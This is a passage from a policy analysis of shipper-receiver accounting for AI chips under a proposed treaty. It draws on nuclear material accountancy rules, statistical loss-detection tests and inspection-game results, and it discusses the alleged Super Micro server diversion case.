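American nuclear rules already treat countable items this way. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), an order for the department's own sites, requires them to investigate any discrepancy in item count, identification, seals or gross weight, however small. Only differences in measured quantities go through a statistical test. Similarly, under the Code of Federal Regulations, plants with the most dangerous material must explain an "alarm" whenever an item isn't where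 the records place it, but a difference between two measured amounts is an alarm only above a threshold.

The department's order also requires sites to investigate gains. For chips, this would include a serial number that the receiver records but the shipper did not, which may be the first sign that someone has been holding undeclared stock.

### The workload from checking every chip

This example assumes that one chip in every 1,000 fails to match when the custodian first compares the lists, and that 25 chips a year are still missing after staff have checked the paperwork. No chip register exists to supply real rates. The operator in the example would have 288 initial mismatches a year. It would also have a separate queue of 1,440 dead chips a year, at the failure rate assumed earlier.

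| Task (all figures assumed) | Cases a year | Time per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the paperwork for an initial mismatch | 288 | 30 minutes | 144 |
| Search both sites for a chip still missing | 25 | 40 hours | 1,000 |
| Retest a dead chip | 1,440 | 15 minutes | 360 |

The total is about 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. At $100 an hour, that would cost $150,000 a year to protect deliveries worth $9 billion. If the mismatch rates were ten times higher, the operator would need six or seven people, which would still be cheap compared with the value of the deliveries.

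If mismatches fell at random, about 68 percent of shipments, or 171 of the 250, would contain at least one. The true share should be lower because real mistakes would probably cluster: a clerk who misses one chip in a tray tends to miss the whole tray. But a rule that stopped every shipment with a mismatch would still stop a large part of the operator's traffic over clerical errors.

Staff who see frequent false alarms also learn to expect an innocent explanation. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plants with the most dangerous material to have enough checks to control the rate of human error in their accounts. A chip custodian could publish each site's error rate for the same purpose, since theft is harder to detect at a site that makes many mistakes.

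### Ignoring a few chips

A treaty could reduce the work by tolerating a fixed number of missing chips. The table compares three rules, assuming that 25 chips remain after the paperwork check and counting every chip as one H100.

| Rule | Searches a year | Chips a thief could take without causing a search |
|---|---|---|
| Search for every missing chip | 25 chips, in about 24 shipments | None |
| Ignore one missing chip per shipment | About 1 shipment | 250 a year |
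| Ignore the first 8 missing chips each year | 17 chips | 8 a year |

Ignoring one chip per shipment would eliminate nearly all the searches, but it would let a careful thief take more than three racks a year. An annual cap on the number of chips ignored is much safer. It has a rough precedent in the rules for reactor fuel plants, which need not track items holding less than 500 grams of uranium-235 each until those items add up to 50 kg.

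But the cap saves only about 320 hours a year, which is too little to justify a standing allowance of eight lost chips. The cap would make more sense if real mismatch rates were far higher than assumed.

Another option is to scale the response to computing performance in H100-equivalents, so that the loss of an old, slow chip gets less attention than the loss of a new one. The Department of Energy similarly counts high-grade plutonium compounds at a third of their weight, and uranium compounds at a quarter, because they are less useful to a bomb-maker than pure metal.

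Scaling investigations to chip performance works well for deciding how quickly to respond and how many people to send. Low performance is a weaker reason to ignore a discrepancy altogether, since checking the paperwork takes half an hour whether the chip is slow or fast.

### How many chips are a significant quantity?

To scale the response to a discrepancy, negotiators need to choose a significant quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, describes the closest existing idea, a "compute threshold" above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be a total number of operations or a processing speed, but the paper does not recommend a level.

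The simplest choice is the treaty's own limit on undeclared clusters, which in the MIRI draft would make the significant quantity 17 H100-equivalents.

The alternative is to start from the training run that the treaty prohibits and work out how many chips could complete it:

chips needed = operations in the run ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available)

Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so it would need about 11,700 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. The limit is 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The last column of the table is for a looser, hypothetical treaty that bans only runs above 10^26 operations.

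| Time available | H100s for 10^23 operations | H100s for 10^24 operations | H100s for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 1 year | 3 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 90 days | 13 | 130 | 13,000 |
| 30 days | 39 | 390 | 39,000 |

The draft's cluster limit of 16 comes from the two-year row, so it assumes a training run lasting two years. A treaty body that was confident of finding stolen chips within 90 days could defend a limit of 130 instead. That confidence would be hard to justify, because Scher and colleagues expect fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to locate.

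The smallest numbers slightly overstate the danger because they don't account for memory. Three H100s have 240 gigabytes in total, too little to train the larger models conveniently.

Much of the disagreement over tolerances comes from different assumptions about which column of the table a treaty belongs in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* aims to detect "many" chips at undeclared locations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, to show that no large quantity has gone into undeclared clusters. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, since a frontier training run needs many chips. These positions are sensible if the treaty resembles the last column, where the example's operator could lose more than 4 percent of its annual traffic before the loss allowed a prohibited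 run within 90 days. Under the MIRI draft, 17 chips are 0.006 percent of that traffic, and a random audit would be very unlikely to detect their loss.

Losses of fewer than 17 H100s are not necessarily harmless. Somebody who legally owns 16 needs only one stolen chip to have a covered cluster. This is mainly a weakness in how the draft treats small holdings, since the same person could also get there by buying one more chip from another small owner.

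### Why the number has to change

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and they conclude that the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls at the same rate. If the trend has held since mid-2025, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about four after fifteen months. A single chip four times as fast as an H100 would reach that threshold.

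The decline may not be smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 in one step. A similar advance would reduce 16 to about two. But the draft bans much of the research that produces such advances, so an effective treaty would slow the decline.

Faster chips don't change the significant quantity in H100-equivalents, but a thief has to carry fewer of them to reach it. Negotiators should therefore write the limit in H100-equivalents, and the register should list the equivalent number of chips for each model.

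Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Either country could block a reduction. If the treaty defined the significant quantity for transfers as a fraction of the cluster limit, the quantity would at least change with the limit, without a second negotiation.

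Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, and say they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. That difficulty doesn't apply to transfers, where a clerk comparing two lists can spot one missing chip as easily as 17. The threshold for a transfer can therefore be lower than the one for a hidden cluster, and on current trends it is falling towards a single chip anyway. The significant quantity is most useful for deciding when to escalate.

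### From mismatch to closed case

Section 74.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out how plants with the most dangerous nuclear material must resolve an alarm. A plant may do so by finding a clerical or computational error that "clearly was the cause", identifying another assignable cause, or confirming that no loss occurred. If the plant has not resolved the alarm by the deadline in its approved plan, it must telephone the NRC within 24 hours, or on the next working day if a weekend or holiday falls in between.

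For chips, the same procedure could run as follows. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. Within one working day, the custodian looks for a clerical error. Staff compare the scans from both docks and search the register for the missing serial number, in case another site has recorded it.
2. Within five working days, the shipper and receiver look for another cause, such as a tray left behind or a crate on the next truck.
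3. Somebody confirms the explanation by finding the chip and making it attest. If it has been destroyed, the custodian needs the certificate.
4. If the case is still open after five working days, the custodian's software notifies the treaty body.

Step 3 is stricter than the nuclear rule, which accepts an assignable cause or proof of no loss. If a faulty scale explains five missing kilograms of uranium, nobody has to produce them, because they were never there. A missing chip with an entry in the accounts did exist, so an honest explanation should end with its location. If the explanation is that the shipper probably left it on a shelf, someone should check the shelf.

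Automatic notice also has a diplomatic advantage, because the treaty body learns of a case when a deadline passes, and nobody has to accuse a company or government of stealing.

If a loss is real, section 74.57 requires the plant to determine how much material is missing, return it to its place if possible, correct the records and, where appropriate, change the system to prevent a repeat. The plant must also be able to assess quickly whether an alleged theft is genuine. For chips, if someone claimed that a particular serial number was for sale abroad, the custodian could ask the site that supposedly holds the chip to attest it that day, using a fresh challenge and with an observer present.

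The level of response could then depend on the total performance of the chips that remain unexplained:

| Chips unexplained | Response |
|---|---|
| Any, on first comparison | Paperwork check; the rest of the shipment goes ahead |
| Any, after the paperwork check | Search at both sites; the receiver holds the affected rack |
| 17 H100-equivalents or more | Notice to the treaty body within 24 hours; the receiver holds the whole shipment; inspectors visit both sites |

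The top level is modelled on the rule for large nuclear losses. A plant that estimates a sudden loss of more than five formula kilograms must notify the NRC within 24 hours and suspend the related processing until it has finished its enquiries. A continuous process may keep running for the first 24 hours while staff check the records for mistakes. A thief who knows the levels can keep each theft below the top one, so the total compared with that level has to include chips still unexplained from earlier shipments.

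### Holding the shipment and inspecting the site

The Department of Energy forbids a receiving site to process material from a shipment with an unresolved, statistically significant difference, unless the two sites have an approved agreement that allows it. With uranium, the reason is that nobody can weigh the original drum again once workers have mixed the powder into a larger batch.

Chips stay identifiable after installation, so the case for holding them is weaker. By installing them, the receiver would lose some leverage over the shipper and physical evidence such as the seals, the packaging and the empty slot where a tray should be.

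Assuming a $36 million shipment loses its value evenly over four years, each day it is held costs about $25,000. Holding all 1,152 chips for a week would cost more than the four missing H100s in the example were worth. Holding only the rack with the empty tray would cost about $1,500 a day. That seems a reasonable price for a search, and photographs and the original seals could preserve most of the evidence if the search took a long time.

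The department's order gives shippers and receivers three ways to settle a significant difference. One side can accept the other's figure. Each can keep its own figure if the authorities responsible for both sites are satisfied that the measurements are valid and nobody has stolen anything. Otherwise the dispute goes to those authorities. Only referral to the authorities suits missing chips. A receiver that accepted the shipper's figure would be signing for chips it doesn't have, and the two sites can't each keep their own figure because two different counts of the same crate can't both be right.

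Before sending inspectors, a treaty body could ask to see particular chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the American export authorities pick serial numbers at random and ask buyers, at short notice, to send those chips to an authorised facility. Staff there would check and return them. The paper presents this as an alternative to site visits and expects it to add only a small fraction to existing shipments of swapped chips. It would need secure storage and trained staff at American diplomatic and commercial posts.

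In a discrepancy case, the request would be targeted instead of random, and a shipper that claimed to have found missing chips could send them in without waiting for an inspector. This only tests claims that a party has made, so it doesn't help when nobody claims to have the chips.

An inspection should cover both sites, because the two records alone don't show which site lost the chips. The MIRI draft already gives inspectors access to declared sites. Searching an undeclared warehouse would be harder, because the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a violation, and the Council acts by consensus. Read literally, that rule means the United States and China could each veto a search on their own territory.

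### Who has to prove what?

The usual test for nuclear material checks whether a difference is larger than measurement error could explain. Coleman says this test assumes that nothing is wrong, so whoever suspects a loss must prove it. For plants outside the United States, he recommends a different test, in which stakeholders first agree on a goal quantity, a loss in one consignment serious enough to hold the goods. The test then assumes that the loss is at least that large until the measurements show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the plant.

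The two tests can give opposite results for the same delivery. In the earlier example, a shipment with 300 kg of uranium-235 had a standard error of 300 g and a limit of error of 600 g. If the goal quantity is 1,000 g, Coleman's stricter margin of two standard errors allows the plant to release the shipment only if the measured difference is below 1,000 − 2 × 300 = 400 g. A difference of 500 g would pass the usual test but fail Coleman's.

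The two tests also create different incentives. If the plant's measurements were twice as uncertain, its limit of error would rise to 1,200 g, so the usual test would allow larger discrepancies. Under the goal-quantity test, the cut-off would fall to −200 g, and the plant could release a shipment only if it appeared to have received at least 200 g more than the shipper sent. More than 60 percent of honest deliveries would fail, which gives the plant a strong reason to buy better scales. Even with the original scales, the goal-quantity test would hold about 9 percent of honest shipments, or 23 a year out of 250, compared with five or six under the usual test.

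Because a count is exact, the two tests agree about chips that are plainly missing. They disagree about chips whose identity nobody has established. In the example shipment, four chips were missing, one had another chip's key, and six didn't answer. If the custodian presumes that the six are genuine, five chips are unaccounted for. If it presumes they aren't, 11 are. For chips twice as fast as an H100, that is 10 or 22 H100-equivalents, one below the significant quantity of 17 and the other above it.

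The MIRI draft leans towards the strict presumption, because it counts a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. This is reasonable, since the holder has the chip and is best placed to prove what it is. But applying the rule mechanically would overwhelm an honest operator. The operator in the example would have about 237 failed chips in repair on an average day, which would keep it in the top level of response all year.

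Silent chips therefore need their own rule. The receiver could lock them in a sealed cabinet, and the custodian could leave them out of the total while the seals were intact and the manufacturer's deadline had not passed. After the deadline, they would count as missing. The seal would stop anybody from removing a silent chip later, but it can't show whether somebody swapped out the genuine chip before delivery. The custodian has to wait for the manufacturer's workshop to determine that.

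## Can small losses across many shipments be detected?

A treaty body can detect small repeated losses if it adds them up over time and can estimate well how many chips go missing for innocent reasons. Nuclear inspectors use the term "protracted diversion" for taking a large total in many small amounts.

If a treaty's inspectors investigated only shipments missing at least five chips, someone who took four from each of the example's 250 shipments would have 1,000 chips by the end of the year, worth about $31 million.

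Even a custodian who searches for every missing chip needs a running total of losses. Staff handle cases one at a time, and each small loss can have a plausible explanation, so only the total can show that there have been too many.

### How a fuel plant adds up its differences

The Westinghouse plant that Coleman describes keeps a chart of its accumulated shipper/receiver differences (SRDs). Staff developed it themselves, because the standard American manual on nuclear accounting statistics had no such method. It works as follows:

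1. For each batch that arrives, staff add the SRD to a running total.
2. They add the variance of that SRD (the square of its standard error) to a second running total.
3. They take the square root of the summed variances and draw limits at plus and minus twice that value.
4. They plot the running total of SRDs between these limits, which spread outwards as more batches arrive.

The plant starts a new chart for each accounting year and then adds the year's data to a longer record. It keeps one chart for all shippers combined and one for each shipper. Coleman advises starting a chart after a change such as a new supplier or new measuring equipment, and restarting it after a repair to see whether the repair worked.

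For example, the earlier shipment of 300 kg of uranium-235 had a standard error of 300 g and a limit of error of 600 g. A thief who takes 200 g from every such shipment stays well below that limit each time. After n shipments, the thief has 200 × n grams, while the limit on the chart is 600 × √n grams. Both figures are 1,800 g at nine shipments, and the stolen total exceeds the limit after that. After 25 shipments, the thief has 5 kg and the limit is 3 kg.

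### Errors that do not average out

This calculation assumes that errors are independent across shipments, but some are not. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of shipments. The total from a systematic error grows in proportion to the number of shipments, as losses from steady theft do.

If r is the random part of the standard error for one shipment and s is the systematic part, the two limits after n shipments are

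limit if every error is new each time = 2 × √(n × (r² + s²))

limit if the systematic errors persist = 2 × √(n × r² + n² × s²)

In the uranium example, r is about 147 g and s about 262 g.

| Shipments | Stolen at 200 g each | Limit if every error is new | Limit if systematic errors persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 kg | 0.6 kg | 0.6 kg |
| 9 | 1.8 kg | 1.8 kg | 4.8 kg |
| 25 | 5.0 kg | 3.0 kg | 13.2 kg |
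| 100 | 20.0 kg | 6.0 kg | 52.4 kg |

In the last column, the limit rises by at least 523 g with every shipment, so a steady theft of 200 g per shipment would never be expected to cross it.

Coleman's paper contains both methods. For the chart, staff add up the variances batch by batch, as in the third column. The paper's general formula for a series of shipments instead squares the total mass and applies the systematic error to all of it, as in the last column. Coleman describes the chart's limits as those of one shipment containing all the material, but only the general formula gives those limits. The two methods agree only if no error carries over from one batch to the next.

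The right limit is probably somewhere in between. Different shippers' biases partly cancel, and plants recalibrate their scales, but the receiver weighs every delivery between calibrations on the same scale. Coleman says that small biases between sites are normal and that the accumulated difference is almost never zero.

The narrow limits are still useful if staff treat an alarm as evidence of a bias, not of theft. Coleman reads the chart this way, dividing the final total by its standard error to estimate how confident the plant can be that at least one bias exists. To find the cause, staff plot net weight and uranium content separately, because theft in transit would probably change the weight, while a laboratory error would change only the analysis. Coleman also recommends picking at least 15 batches at random in each accounting period and analysing them repeatedly, to find biases in shippers'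 figures that the receiver would otherwise accept.

*Evaluation of Simultaneous Testing Procedures for Nuclear Materials Control and Accounting* (Bowen, 1982) reports simulations for the American nuclear regulator that compared the required test, which looked at each accounting period alone, with three tests of the accumulated total. The cumulative tests were considerably better at finding "trickle" losses when successive errors tended to have opposite signs, but the required test was better when they tended to have the same sign.

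Bowen's favourable result for cumulative tests doesn't automatically apply to SRDs. He thought errors of the same sign were unrealistic, but he was studying a plant's inventories, where one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. A stocktaking error that makes one period's balance too high therefore makes the next one too low. Deliveries weighed on the same biased scale, however, have errors of the same sign.

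Analysts can first try to remove the persistent part of a series of shipper-receiver differences (SRDs), then examine the remainder. *Time Series Analysis of Shipper Receiver Differences* (Laszlo and Yousif, 1992), by two IAEA staff members, suggested this for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. It argued that the way a plant operates can cause trends in the series, and that analysts could largely account for them. But a steady theft also looks like a trend, so an analyst should remove a trend only after finding its cause.

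### A running total for chips

Chip records are easier to add up across shipments than records of weighed material, because counting avoids the consistent error of a scale that reads heavy. The previous estimate was that 25 chips a year, or 0.1 per shipment, would still be missing after staff had checked the paperwork. If these losses are independent, the yearly number will vary around 25 with a standard deviation of √25 = 5.

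Now suppose a thief also takes an average of one chip per five shipments. By the end of the year, 75 chips are missing, ten standard deviations more than expected. No single shipment would look odd, because about 10 percent of shipments are missing a chip even without theft, and the thief raises that to 26 percent.

Innocent losses might not be independent. If chips always went missing in trays of four, the standard deviation of the yearly number lost would be 10 instead of 5. The theft would then put losses five standard deviations above the expected number, which would still be easy to detect.

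A year is a long time to wait, however. The usual way to raise an alarm sooner is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which factories use for quality control. The custodian keeps a number S, starting at zero, and updates it after each shipment:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − k)

Here x is the number of chips missing from the shipment, and k is a reference value that the custodian subtracts for each shipment. When S reaches a chosen limit h, the custodian raises an alarm. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of perfect deliveries doesn't offset later thefts.

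The reference value has to lie between the innocent rate of loss and the rate the custodian wants to detect. For counts there is a formula. If chips go missing independently at an average rate of λ per shipment, the probability of finding x missing chips is e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!. The custodian compares this probability at the innocent rate λ₀ with the probability at the higher rate λ₁. The logarithm of the ratio is

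x × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

This is positive when the shipment looks more like theft and negative when it looks more innocent. Dividing by ln(λ₁/λ₀) turns it into x − k, with

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

In the example λ₀ is 0.1 and λ₁ is 0.3, so k = 0.2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.18. Rounding this to 0.2 simplifies the arithmetic. Each shipment lowers S by 0.2 and each missing chip raises it by 1, so five missing chips in ten shipments would normally raise it by 3.

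### Choosing the alarm limit

A low limit gives a quick alarm but more false ones. The table shows the averages for the example's rates, with k at 0.2.

| Alarm limit h | Shipments between false alarms | Shipments before the theft causes an alarm | Chips stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 551 (2.2 years) | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,019 (8 years) | 34 | 7 |
| 5 | 7,220 (29 years) | 44 | 9 |
| 6 | 25,500 (102 years) | 54 | 11 |

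With a limit of 4, the custodian would detect the theft after about seven weeks, when the thief had seven chips. That is well below the significant quantity of 17 H100s under the MIRI draft.

Raising the limit by one multiplies the time between false alarms by about 3.6 but delays a real alarm by only ten shipments. If one body watches 100 routes as busy as the example's, with a separate chart for each, a limit of 4 would produce about 12 false alarms a year. A limit of 6 would cut this to about one, but the thief would steal four more chips before the alarm. Setting separate charts for each shipper, receiver, chip model and carrier would multiply the number of charts, and the custodian would have to raise the limit further to keep false alarms rare.

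Running several different tests on the same data also raises the rate of false alarms. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, compared tests for a model reprocessing plant that handled 1,000 tonnes a year. They rejected a proposal to use all the tests at once because the rate of false alarms would get out of control. They also found that no test was best in all circumstances, and left the choice to governments and safeguards authorities.

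The averages in the table assume an innocent rate of 0.1. If the true rate were 0.2, the chart would have no downward drift and would eventually raise an alarm at an honest site. A new register would have no history, so its custodian would have to collect data for some months before setting k. Any thefts during those months would be included in the estimated innocent rate. Comparing the site with others would help, unless chips were being stolen at all of them.

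### One test at the end, or many along the way?

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish quality control, where faults aren't planned to avoid detection, from inspection games, where the inspector has to assume that the other side plans its violations strategically. For example, a thief who knows that a test is most sensitive in some months will steal in the others.

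The main mathematical result favours a single test of the total. Suppose the inspector fixes the probability of a false alarm for the whole year, and the thief wants a total of M but can divide it between the accounting periods however he likes. The inspector's best choice is to ignore the intermediate balances and test only their sum. This gives the highest detection probability that the inspector can guarantee whatever the thief does. Avenhaus and his colleagues credit the result to Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. If the measurement errors follow the normal distribution, the guaranteed probability is

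detection probability = Φ(M/σ − u)

where σ is the standard deviation of the summed balance, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and u depends on the false alarm probability (1.64 for 5 percent).

The formula contains only the total M, so the thief gains nothing by choosing when to steal. A test that gave some periods more weight would give him a reason to steal in the others. His best plan against a well-informed inspector is to spread the thefts according to how much each period's error contributes to the error of the total. If all periods are equally uncertain, he takes the same amount in each.

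In the chip example, suppose the thief takes 17 chips a year, or about one from every fifteenth shipment. A custodian who waits until the end of the year and raises an alarm at 32 or more missing chips has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and about a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft. The CUSUM chart with a limit of 4 has about the same chance of a false alarm within a year (11 percent) but detects only about 75 percent of such thefts in that time, partly because its reference value is meant for larger thefts.

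But when the chart does raise an alarm, it does so earlier than the year-end test. If a thief takes 50 chips a year, the year-end test will almost certainly detect the loss, but only after he has taken all 50. The chart would usually detect it by the time he had taken seven.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg describe this as a conflict between maximizing the chance of detection and detecting losses early. Inspectors should test as late as possible to maximize the chance of detection, but should test the intermediate balances to detect losses early. They say early detection has no equivalent of the theorem about the total. Any ordinary test that runs forever will also eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers have to specify the average time between false alarms instead of their probability. A test that never ends also fits badly with inspectors' need to tell governments at regular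 intervals that nothing is missing.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, modeled a game between an operator, who decides whether and when to divert material, and an inspector, who decides when to raise an alarm. When the timing of detection didn't matter, the inspector's best strategy was again to test the summed balances, except in some cases where the errors in the two accounting periods were very unequal. They then penalized late detection and let the operator abandon a diversion halfway through. That version was too complex to solve exactly, so they computed examples with two accounting periods.

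The inspector now tested in the first period as well as the second. As the inspector's penalty for late detection rose from 0.05 to 0.6 (compared with 1 for an undetected diversion), the first-period alarm threshold fell by nearly half. The operator responded by shifting diversion to the second period, which reduced the share taken in the first from 50 to 32 percent. The probability that a diversion would go unnoticed stayed near 60 percent. That figure depends on the penalties and error sizes chosen for the example, so it is not an estimate for real plants. In the computed solutions, the operator never used the option to retreat.

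Penalties had a larger effect than timing. In one set of examples, raising the operator's penalty for being caught from 1 to 6 reduced the probability that he diverted anything from 73 to 41 percent. It also allowed the inspector to be less suspicious, which cut the false alarm probability from 22 to under 2 percent. But the diversions that still happened were much more likely to succeed. The alarm limit and the punishment in a chip treaty should therefore be negotiated together.

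The games also suggest a weakness in the CUSUM chart that doesn't show up in its averages. A thief who can see the chart, such as a manager at the receiving site, can limit his thefts to times when S is low. The chart tolerates a long-run average of 0.2 missing chips per shipment, and innocent losses account for 0.1, so he could take about 25 chips a year while rarely causing an alarm. The thefts would show up in the yearly total, because about 50 chips would be missing instead of the expected 25.

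A custodian could therefore use both tests, with a higher alarm limit for each. A chart with a limit of 5 would give a false alarm in about 3 percent of years, and a year-end limit of 38 missing chips would do so in about 1 percent. Together they would give a false alarm in fewer than one year in 20. The custodian should also avoid telling either site the current value of S.

### Stolen chips booked as broken

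All of this concerns chips that the accounts list as missing. A thief would be safer stealing a working chip and having an accomplice record it as dead on arrival.

At the example's invented failure rate of one chip in 200, the operator receives 1,440 dead chips a year. Suppose a thief steals another 144 and the receiver records them as dead too, so the accounts show 1,584. If the custodian knows that the true rate is exactly one in 200, the standard deviation of the yearly number is √1,440, or about 38, and the recorded total is 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

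If the rate itself is uncertain by 10 percent, the expected number is 1,440 ± 144. The combined standard deviation is √(1,440 + 144²) = 149, so a theft of 144 H100s is about one standard deviation, which nobody would investigate. That is more than eight times the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster.

Waiting doesn't make the theft easier to detect. After four years the thief has taken 576 chips, but the uncertainty in the expected number of failures has also grown fourfold, to 576 chips. An error in the assumed failure rate has the same sign in every shipment, so it accumulates in the chip accounts as the error from a biased scale does in the uranium accounts.

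How serious the problem is depends on how often chips actually fail on arrival. A treaty body would need figures for this, because failure rates from running data centres also include failures caused by months of use.

| Chips dead on arrival | Dead chips expected a year | How far 144 thefts stand out if the rate is known | If the rate is uncertain by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 288 | 8.5 standard deviations | 4.3 |
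| 1 in 200 | 1,440 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 50 | 5,760 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

If the failure rate is one in 1,000, the custodian could detect the theft from the totals with only a rough estimate of that rate, but at one in 50 the theft would be hard to detect even if the custodian knew the rate exactly.

To detect the theft in the middle row at two standard deviations, the custodian would have to know the failure rate to within about 4 percent. About 550 failures would be enough to estimate a fixed rate that precisely, but the rate probably isn't fixed. It could differ between chip models, production batches and carriers, and it could change when a manufacturer alters its packaging. An honest operator might see 10 percent more failures than another operator for any of these reasons.

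Small losses can be detected by examining dead chips instead of only counting them. If the custodian picks dead chips at random and the manufacturer's workshop identifies each from its silicon, the sampling formula used for deliveries also applies to dead chips. If 144 of 1,584 supposedly dead chips were dummies or absent, 48 checks a year, or fewer than one a week, would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Each dummy found would be direct evidence, whereas the totals would only raise suspicion.

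The custodian has to choose the chips, because a dishonest receiver would send only the real failures. The receiver also must not scrap dead chips before the custodian has had a chance to pick them. The workshop has to match each chip's identity with the register, because otherwise a thief could buy old broken chips and hand those over.

The workshop may not be able to identify every chip. Suppose it examines every dead chip but fails to identify one in ten of the genuine ones. About 144 genuine chips a year would then remain unidentified, and a thief who made his 144 substitutes unidentifiable would double that number. The excess would be more than seven standard deviations, even with 10 percent uncertainty in the expected number. Checking the dead chips therefore reduces both the innocent losses that could hide a theft and the uncertainty about them.

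### One substituted chip per shipment

A thief might also swap a working chip for an older one and put the original label on the older chip. The count would match and the replacement would work, so neither running total would include it. Only attestation would reveal the swap.

For a single shipment, a sample of 46 chips is designed to find a missing rack. It has only a 4 percent chance (46/1,152) of including one particular chip. But if the thief substitutes one chip in every shipment, the receiver gets 250 chances a year to find one. The probability of missing all of them is

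(1 − 46/1,152)^250 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 27,000. On average the receiver would find the first substitute after 25 shipments, or five weeks.

The thief would then have 25 chips, already more than 17, and a small chance of lasting much longer. The probability of detection would reach 95 percent after 74 shipments. To reach 95 percent by the seventeenth substitute, the receiver would have to test 187 chips in each shipment, almost the same as the 185 tests needed to find 17 substitutes that arrive together. The thief gains almost nothing by spreading the substitutes out, because each one has about the same chance of being in the sample wherever he puts it.

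This is an important difference from the rule that ignored fewer than five missing chips, under which thefts spread across shipments went undetected. It also strengthens the case for testing every chip in a rack at start-up, since the receiver would then find each substitute in the shipment it arrived in.

According to Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), IAEA experts assume that somebody has diverted one significant quantity and calculate the probability of finding at least one falsified item. They repeat this for scenarios ranging from a few items with large defects to many items with small ones, and report the lowest probability. A chip treaty could use the same method to compare all these routes for diverting 17 H100-equivalents, including thefts spread over a year and thefts recorded as failures. Under the example's assumptions, thefts recorded as failures would have the lowest probability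 of detection, unless the custodian had a workshop checking the chips reported as failed.

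## What can matching records not detect?

Comparing shipper and receiver records exposes a missing chip only when the records differ. They will agree if both sites file the same false entry, if a fake chip carries the right label, if the receiver moves the chips elsewhere after signing for them, or if nobody declared the chips. A treaty would therefore need other checks as well.

| How the chip is lost | Would a shipper/receiver difference appear? | Check most likely to show the loss |
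|---|---|---|
| Both ends file the same false list | No | An unannounced physical inventory at the receiving site |
| The labels are genuine but the goods are not | Not if the receiver only scans labels | A cryptographic challenge to the chips |
| The receiver signs, then moves the chips elsewhere | No | An unannounced inventory or a location check |
| Nobody declared the chips | No | Production totals from the factories |

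One criminal case in New York allegedly involved genuine labels on fake goods, insiders at both companies, and servers that moved on after delivery.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people linked to an American server manufacturer (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors do not name the company, but Super Micro, a Californian firm that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, has acknowledged the connection, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

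Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 a firm in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers, they say, went from American assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without an export licence. The prosecutors' figure for servers that reached China, at least $510 million worth, covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025.

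The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Super Micro's own compliance staff. They staged replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, then reused some for a Department of Commerce inspection that December. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes before the inspection.

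If both companies had been declared sites under a chip treaty, their records of these deliveries would probably have shown no shipper/receiver difference. Super Micro would have accurately recorded the servers going out, and Company-1 would have accurately recorded them coming in. Scanning the stickers at a later inspection might not have helped either, if the replicas carried the right numbers.

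Asking the servers for an answer signed by their chips would have exposed the replicas, which had no working chips. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, testing any one is enough. If half are, testing five at random gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

Location checks would have been less useful. The indictment covers Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service cannot attest the H100 or H200. Company-1 also claimed to be storing the servers, which would have explained why they were switched off. A treaty deadline for attesting delivered chips would remove that excuse.

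An inspector could also check whether the buyer has anywhere to run its chips. If half of the $2.5 billion paid for chips, at the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 for an H100, the buyer would have around 40,000 of them. At up to 700 watts each, running them all would take up to 28 megawatts before cooling, and the inspector could ask to see the electricity bills. The indictment suggests that Super Micro's compliance team had similar doubts, because it put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

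### What a court has established so far

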